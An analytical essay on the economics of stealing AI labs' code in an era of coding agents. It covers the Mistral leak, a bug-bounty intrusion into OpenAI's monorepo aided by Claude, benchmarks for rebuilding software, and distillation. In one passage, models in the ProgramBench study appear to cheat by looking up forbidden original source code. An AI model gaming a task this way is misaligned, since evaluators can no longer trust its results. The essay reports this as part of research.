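Mistral's two accounts differ in what they cover. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to a developer's device, reports no effect on the company's global infrastructure and doesn't mention stolen repositories. In a press statement reported in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company confirmed that the criminals had got into a code management system, but said that the data was not part of its core code repositories and that its research environments, hosted services and user data were safe.

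The two dozen sample names in the listing hint at what a buyer might have got. "Mistral-inference-internal" sounds like a private version of the library Mistral publishes for running its models, and "xformers" is the name of a public library from Meta. Several others seem to be customer projects, including one that mentions the drug company Pfizer. The names are weak evidence of what the code was, and the listing included no samples of it for a buyer to check. But if the names are a fair guide, much of the code was either close to something public or of no use for training a model.

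On 17 September somebody posted a new advertisement, "Selling mistral.ai Source Code", on a criminal forum. Mistral denied any intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code on offer looked a lot like what leaked in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, either the first seller never found a buyer or the promise of an exclusive sale was worthless. No lab or company is publicly known to have used any of it.

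#### What the price suggests

The asking price in May came to about $56 per repository. GitHub's code was offered for less, at roughly $25 per repository. CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories* reports that GitHub confirmed a hacker had taken at least 3,800 of its internal repositories. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TeamPCP and another group, LAPSUS$, offered GitHub's repositories together for $95,000.

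These prices are probably better evidence about the criminal market than about what the code could do for a capable lab. They are lower than the stand-in view would suggest, since sellers ought to be able to ask for millions if anyone with an agent could turn a lab's repository into a working system. But there are many other reasons for a low price. Buyers can't check the code or trust the seller, and the companies best able to use it would risk prosecution and ruinous lawsuits. Mistral also says that its most important code wasn't in the stolen material.

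Buying the files is a small part of the total cost of exploiting them. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $25,000 pays for about three hours on a cluster of 4,000 chips. A two-month training run on that cluster would cost about $11.5 million, not counting failed attempts. A criminal group could have an agent explain every line of the code and still lack a cluster, training data and anyone who knows when to stop a bad run. It might rent chips, but it would then spend millions on a model that had to compete with free open-weight ones.

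That may be why TeamPCP tried to sell the code. In The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, police describe an organised syndicate that compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed over 500,000 credentials and stole at least 300 gigabytes of data. Mistral's five gigabytes would be less than 2% of that. A group with so many victims makes money by moving on to the next one and has little reason to spend months on a single codebase. Two men, aged 21 and 23, face a combined 14 charges for their alleged part in the group.

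A criminal could run a small program, such as an ordinary web service or a client like the leaked Claude Code, on rented machines. Training code is harder for a criminal to use because of what it is for.

### Hacktron's access to OpenAI's monorepo

A small team may now be able to reach code that it could never use. In July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to help them get from OpenAI's community forum into its internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, and received $6,500. The repository holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to sources cited in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026).

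Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb reports that they opened one harmless pull request, a proposed change to the code, and did not read the source. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that OpenAI's own review found limited reading of code and of metadata, such as information about the repositories. Both could be true if opening the pull request loaded a few files that nobody studied. In either case, the researchers did not take a full copy of the code or use it. According to the same article, the repository doesn't contain model weights.

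The researchers got in through an employee's account that was connected to OpenAI's coding agent. They wrote that staff can also connect chat and email to these tools, so their theoretical reach was "huge". For a while, an intruder would have had much of what a departing employee has, including an agent already set up to work in the code. But this access depended on the account. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report, and a thief cut off then would have had only the files already copied.

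The incident also worried OpenAI enough that it at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, according to its president, Greg Brockman.

### Hosted agents and open-weight models

Most of the best coding agents are hosted, meaning they run models on the provider's computers. Providers can log what customers do, and they decide who may have an account and what the model will help with. Hacktron's researchers, for example, had a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reserves for qualified security researchers. Such rules don't keep everyone out. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies used large networks of accounts to learn from Claude's outputs. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that US agencies have since accused six Chinese firms of this practice.

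An open-weight model runs on the user's own machines, so no provider can deny or withdraw access. The less capable these models are than the best closed ones, the more a thief loses by relying on them.

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months on repository work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in public Python projects, Anthropic reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 passed that about five months later, in July, with 65.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November 2025, and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 came within a point of it less than three months later, in February 2026. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months across many benchmarks. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In late 2026 the best open-weight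 models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

The gap on stolen code may be wider than the gap in those SWE-bench scores, because developers reported the scores for their own models and the projects are public. An open-weight model can also be strong outside programming. Mistral's version 4, announced in October 2026, does very well on cybersecurity tests but less well at programming, according to Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026). Mistral released its latest model for download later that month, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports.

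A lag of a few months can matter a lot while agents are improving this quickly. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, answered nearly twice as many of the SWE Atlas questions as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so a thief whose agent was five months behind that summer would have got about half as many complete answers as one with the newer model. But stolen code doesn't change, so the same thief could put the same questions to a better open-weight model the following winter.

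Waiting matters little if the secret is a training method that stays useful for years, but a great deal if it gives an advantage for only a few weeks. Open-weight models may already be able to handle ordinary ports. Willison ported JustHTML with a model from December 2025, and given these lags, an open-weight model could probably do the same by now. It is less certain that one could repeat the Bun port. Running dozens of copies of a large model at once, as Sumner did, also takes many chips, which a lab would have but a lone employee would have to rent.

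### Hiring the authors

A rival with enough money can get much of the missing knowledge without AI or theft by hiring the people who have it. California, where several of the leading labs are based, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. New hires can't legally bring files or pass on trade secrets, but they can use their general skill and experience, including a sense of how a large training run should look. It can be hard to tell trade secrets from general skill, and this was part of the dispute between xAI and OpenAI.

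Recruits from the team that wrote the code can supply most of what a repository lacks. They remember which ideas failed, what went wrong on the cluster and what the team meant to try next, although some of that is confidential too. But few could recite the hundreds of settings in a training configuration, which a repository records, and the details they do remember start to go out of date the day they leave. Stolen code and a recruited author would therefore each make the other more useful. An AI agent is a closer substitute for the recruit's knowledge of the files than for the recruit's judgement.

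Labs' pay offers suggest that they value that judgement highly. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth $100 million or more, enough to rent the 4,000-chip cluster for about 17 months. Labs had coding agents by then, though much weaker ones, and evidently still thought they needed such people. But the offers also paid for the researchers' future ideas and for keeping them away from competitors, so only part of the money was for what they already knew about another lab's systems.

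A state-backed lab may find it harder to hire the engineers who wrote the code than to steal it, because they may refuse to move or be unable to get permission to work there. If so, the lab would gain more than a Californian rival from an agent that could answer questions in the engineers' place. A criminal seller would gain less from such an agent, because it would have no cluster to run the code on even if one of the engineers agreed to help.

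## Whether cheaper software makes theft less worthwhile

An organisation that wants a lab's software can steal it or write its own, and coding agents make both cheaper. One view is that they cut the cost of writing software so much that theft is hardly worth the trouble, but that depends on how far each cost has fallen.

### The saving from theft

Let R be the replacement cost of a system before agents existed, and E the exploitation cost of a stolen copy. If agents divide R by r and E by e, the thief saves:

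absolute saving = R/r − E/e

Dividing this by R/r gives the saving as a share of what it would now cost to build the system:

proportional saving = 1 − (E/R) × (r/e)

Without agents, r and e are both 1. The proportional saving rises only if e is greater than r, that is, if agents speed up exploitation more than they speed up building.

In this invented example, a system takes 1,000 engineer-months to build and 400 to exploit once stolen. The 400 months are divided among the five tasks, and agents help much more with some than with others.

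| Task | Months before agents | Speed-up | Months with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| Rebuilding its environment | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Porting | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Debugging | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Operating | 80 | 1.25 | 64 |
| Total | 400 | about 3.5 | 113 |

Before agents, theft saved 600 of the 1,000 months of work needed to build a replacement (R), or 60%. If agents make building four times faster, R falls to 250 months and theft saves 137, or about 55%. The stolen code would then take less than a third of the work it used to, but theft would save less, both in months and as a share of R. Operating would rise from a fifth of the thief's work to more than half.

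If agents also made operating four times faster, E would fall to 69, and theft would save 181 months, or about 72%. The proportional saving returns to its old level of 60% when operating is about 1.6 times faster. Whether the proportional saving rises or falls therefore depends on how much agents speed up operating, the task with the least evidence.

However, anyone who builds the system also has to operate it. If R includes the same 80 months of operating, faster operating also lowers R, from 250 months to 206. Theft then still saves 137 months, but this is now about 67% of R.

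The absolute saving matters most to somebody deciding whether a single theft is worth it. If breaking in and risking prosecution are as bad as 200 months of work, the theft was worthwhile when it saved 600 months but isn't when it saves 137. Agents may also make breaking in less work, as Hacktron's 72 hours suggest, but they don't make prosecution less severe. The proportional saving matters more to a state programme that has a fixed staff and wants one system after another. With 1,000 months of labour, it could once build one such system or exploit two and a half stolen ones. With agents, it could build four or exploit nearly nine, so theft still more than doubles the number of systems it gets.

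### Rebuilding software without its source

Some of the best evidence on the cost of rebuilding software with AI comes from projects in which agents rebuilt existing software instead of copying its code. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to make vinext, a replacement for Vercel's popular website-building framework Next.js. Cloudflare had tried to do this once before and failed. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that Claude wrote almost every line in under a week, and that vinext covers 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers. The work cost about $1,100 in fees for using Claude, not counting Faulkner's time.

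Gergely, in *The Pulse*, estimates that AI made this job at least 100 times faster, but also cites an average gain of only about 10% that programmers report for their work in general. The gain was probably larger here because the agent could check its work with tests, many of which Faulkner had taken from Next.js. Faulkner also credits the thorough public documentation, the existing build tool Vite, which handled much of the difficult functionality, and a recent improvement in models. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing.

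The factor of 100 also overstates what vinext achieved, because it compares a partial rebuild with a finished product. Faulkner calls vinext experimental, and at launch it couldn't prepare a site's pages in advance as Next.js does. Gergely points out that the customer said to be using it in production was running a beta site without meaningful traffic, and that Vercel's chief executive attacked vinext's security. Vinext has about 67,000 lines of code, compared with 194,000 in the core of Next.js, partly because it leaves out old features. Next.js is also open source, and Claude sometimes read its internals to track down a bug, so the rebuild wasn't done entirely without the original code.

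Anthropic's C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions for a chip, is a cleaner test. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it in Rust without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of chip, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

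The agents could still compare their work with a finished compiler. When they began compiling Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established public compiler, compile most of the files and left only the rest to Claude's compiler. If Linux failed to start, the problem was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could search a different set of files. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other such feedback.

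The compiler also has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last stages of compilation were still unreliable. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produces more efficient programs. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but did not fully succeed. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and languages, was generally impressed but concluded that cheap implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

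#### Programs that agents can run but not read

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* withholds the source more strictly. The agent can run the original program but can't read its code. It also gets documentation and sample tests, and has to write a new program with exactly the same output. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $4,000 a week, the engineer would cost roughly 30 to 270 times as much as the agent.

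That is one of the successes, and other tasks are harder. A single attempt at one of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600. The programs are also public, so a model may have memorised parts of their code. Memorisation is probably not the main explanation for the successes, though, because Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did seem to have memorised.

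The budget makes a large difference. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark with 200 programs, and Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Its runs cost an average of $3.81 per program, with a limit of six hours. The programs differ from those in MirrorCode and newer models have since appeared, but an estimate of r based on $4 runs would probably be much too low.

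Yang, Lieret and colleagues let four models use the internet but forbade them to look up the original code. Three of the models appeared to cheat on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up that code. These figures are rough because the AI judges that inspected the runs often disagreed, but they suggest that agents find source code useful even when they have the finished program to study.

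#### What the source still saves

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, give a better idea of what the source is worth. They had GPT-5.6 Sol lead teams of agents on ProgramBench and varied what the extra agents did. The extra agents helped most when they explored the original program and planned the new one before any agent wrote code. A dollar spent this way raised the score about 1.6 times as much as a dollar spent on any other arrangement.

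On a second benchmark, Commit0, agents start with the original's file layout, its tests, and its functions with the code inside them removed. Extra agents helped most by writing code, because the files already contained much of the plan. A thief also has the code inside the functions, and so can skip most of the exploring. But the experiment used only 16 Commit0 tasks, all based on public libraries that the models had probably seen.

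Exploring is also getting cheaper. Samway and colleagues used a strong model to direct much cheaper ones that did the exploring. This setup achieved nearly half the improvement of using strong models throughout, for about 14% of the extra cost. It may therefore soon cost very little for a competitor who can run the original program to learn what it does.

A competitor can't do this with a lab's training system, however, because only the lab can run it, whereas anybody can run GCC or install Next.js. Outsiders have just the finished model and whatever the lab has published. Yang, Lieret and colleagues liken running a program to asking a product manager how it should behave. A competitor rebuilding a training system can do neither, so the factors of 30 or more probably don't apply. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI also had no original to copy, and it estimated that agents let it write a new product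 about ten times faster, but the product was an ordinary one that the team had designed itself.

Private tests may increase a thief's advantage over a competitor who rebuilds the software, because the thief gets the tests with the repository and the competitor has to work without them. Gergely suggests that companies could keep their tests private to make their software harder to rebuild. The makers of the database SQLite already do this with their most thorough test suite, which they sell. As agents get better at working from tests, stealing a private test suite becomes more worthwhile.

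#### Ordinary products

For ordinary software, r is still rising quickly. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests agents on 17 web products modelled on widely used ones. An agent builds each product through a series of feature requests, and a build succeeds only if it passes all its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product has 32 plans on average, so even a 98% chance of passing each one would give a perfect build only about half the time if failures were independent.

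Across three releases of one model family, the share of perfect builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. No open-weight model delivered a working product. A group limited to open-weight models therefore has a lower r than a company that can use the best hosted ones, and may have more reason to steal ordinary code. But its e is probably lower too, since it would need the same weaker agents to get the stolen code working.

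None of these projects measured r and e on the same program. Their prices also don't show that having the source makes an agent's work cheaper. Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents per line without the source of an existing compiler, and the Bun port cost about 31 cents per line with the source. But the Bun port had to replace a product already in use, whereas the compiler was only meant to demonstrate what agents could do.

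### Results that took experiments to find

A training repository also records choices somebody made by running experiments. Agents make it cheaper to write the code for an experiment, but each run still needs the same number of chips for the same number of hours.

In an invented example, a lab develops a training recipe with 40 settings and chooses each setting after 25 small runs of 500 chip-hours. The 1,000 runs use 500,000 chip-hours, which cost $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Programming costs another $3 million, for a total of $4 million. If agents cut the programming cost to a tenth, the total falls to $1.3 million, so r, the old cost divided by the new, is only about 3. Even if programming were free, the runs would still cost $1 million, so r could not exceed 4.

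A thief gets all 40 settings without doing the 1,000 runs. Suppose it takes $160,000 of engineers' time to find the settings and work out what they do, and $40,000 to test each one once on different chips. The thief then spends $200,000 on something that would cost a competitor $1 million in computing, a saving of $800,000. If agents cut the $160,000 to $16,000, the thief spends $56,000 while the competitor still spends $1 million, so the saving rises to $944,000. For this part of the repository, agents make theft more worthwhile on both measures, contrary to the cheap-software view.

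The thief would save less if some of the settings failed on different chips. But some results appear only in large runs. Comparing two settings in two-month runs on 4,000 chips would cost about $23 million at the same price, so a lab would rarely do it on purpose. It may instead learn these results from a run that went wrong, and then change a line in a configuration file.

Experiments take time as well as money. If a lab found a method through ten two-week rounds of experiments, each dependent on the results of the last, a competitor following the same path would need 20 weeks even with unlimited chips and instant programming. In a race between labs, those weeks could matter more than the cost of the chips.

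Agents could still reduce the cost of experiments by choosing them better. If a competitor's agents could find equally good settings in 500 runs instead of 1,000, the cost would drop to $500,000 and the thief's saving to $444,000. Kinniment and colleagues report that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so the cost of finding good settings may be falling too. So far, though, there is stronger evidence that agents reduce the cost of writing code than of making discoveries.

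The same goes for the evaluation suites that Schwab wants companies to protect, and for internal datasets that competitors can't easily recreate. Within minutes, an agent can write the program that runs an evaluation, but somebody still has to know which questions are worth including.

Tsang and colleagues advise companies to weigh the cost of securing intellectual property against the falling cost of generating software. Cheaper software probably does make theft less worthwhile for most of a lab's repository, such as its dashboards and job-launching scripts. But a lab that valued its whole repository at the average cost per line would undervalue the few lines that hold the 40 settings.

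### Learning from a rival model's outputs

A lab can benefit from a rival's experiments without the rival's code by asking the rival's model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The answers reflect the rival's discoveries without describing them.

Buying a model's answers to train on is fairly cheap. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, two million questions of 500 tokens each would cost $10,000, and answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. The lab would also have to pay for training, but it could use its own software on its own chips and would have no unfamiliar code to read, port or debug.

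A lab that trains on a rival's outputs would get a model that behaves more like the rival's on the kinds of question it asked. It would not learn how the rival chose its training data, kept a run stable or divided the work among thousands of chips. A stolen training method, by contrast, may improve several generations of models. The lab would have to collect new outputs whenever the rival released something better, and it would probably stay behind the model it was copying, at least in the skills it copied.

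Providers can also interfere with attempts to copy their models. According to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, Fable 5 uses programs called classifiers to look for attempts to train competing models on its answers. When they flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. That would make the copied answers less useful, though the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of using large networks of accounts evidently thought the effort worthwhile. The owner of a codebase has no such control over a stolen copy.

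Distillation changes the sum because a thief should compare theft with the cheapest alternative, not just with building the same system. If learning from outputs gives a good enough result at a cost of D, the saving becomes:

absolute saving = the smaller of R/r and D, minus E/e

In the example with 1,000 engineer-months, suppose D is equivalent to 100 months. Exploiting the stolen code takes 113 months with agents, so theft is now 13 months worse than the alternative. If agents made operating four times faster, theft would save 31 months instead of 181.

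How low D is depends on what the thief wants. For a company that only wants to offer a capable chatbot, a free open-weight model may be good enough, in which case D is close to zero and the company has little reason to steal training code. For a lab that already trains models and has fallen behind, a rival model's outputs may be the quickest way to catch up in a particular skill. But a lab that wants to overtake its rival needs better methods, which it can't get by buying outputs at $50 per million tokens.
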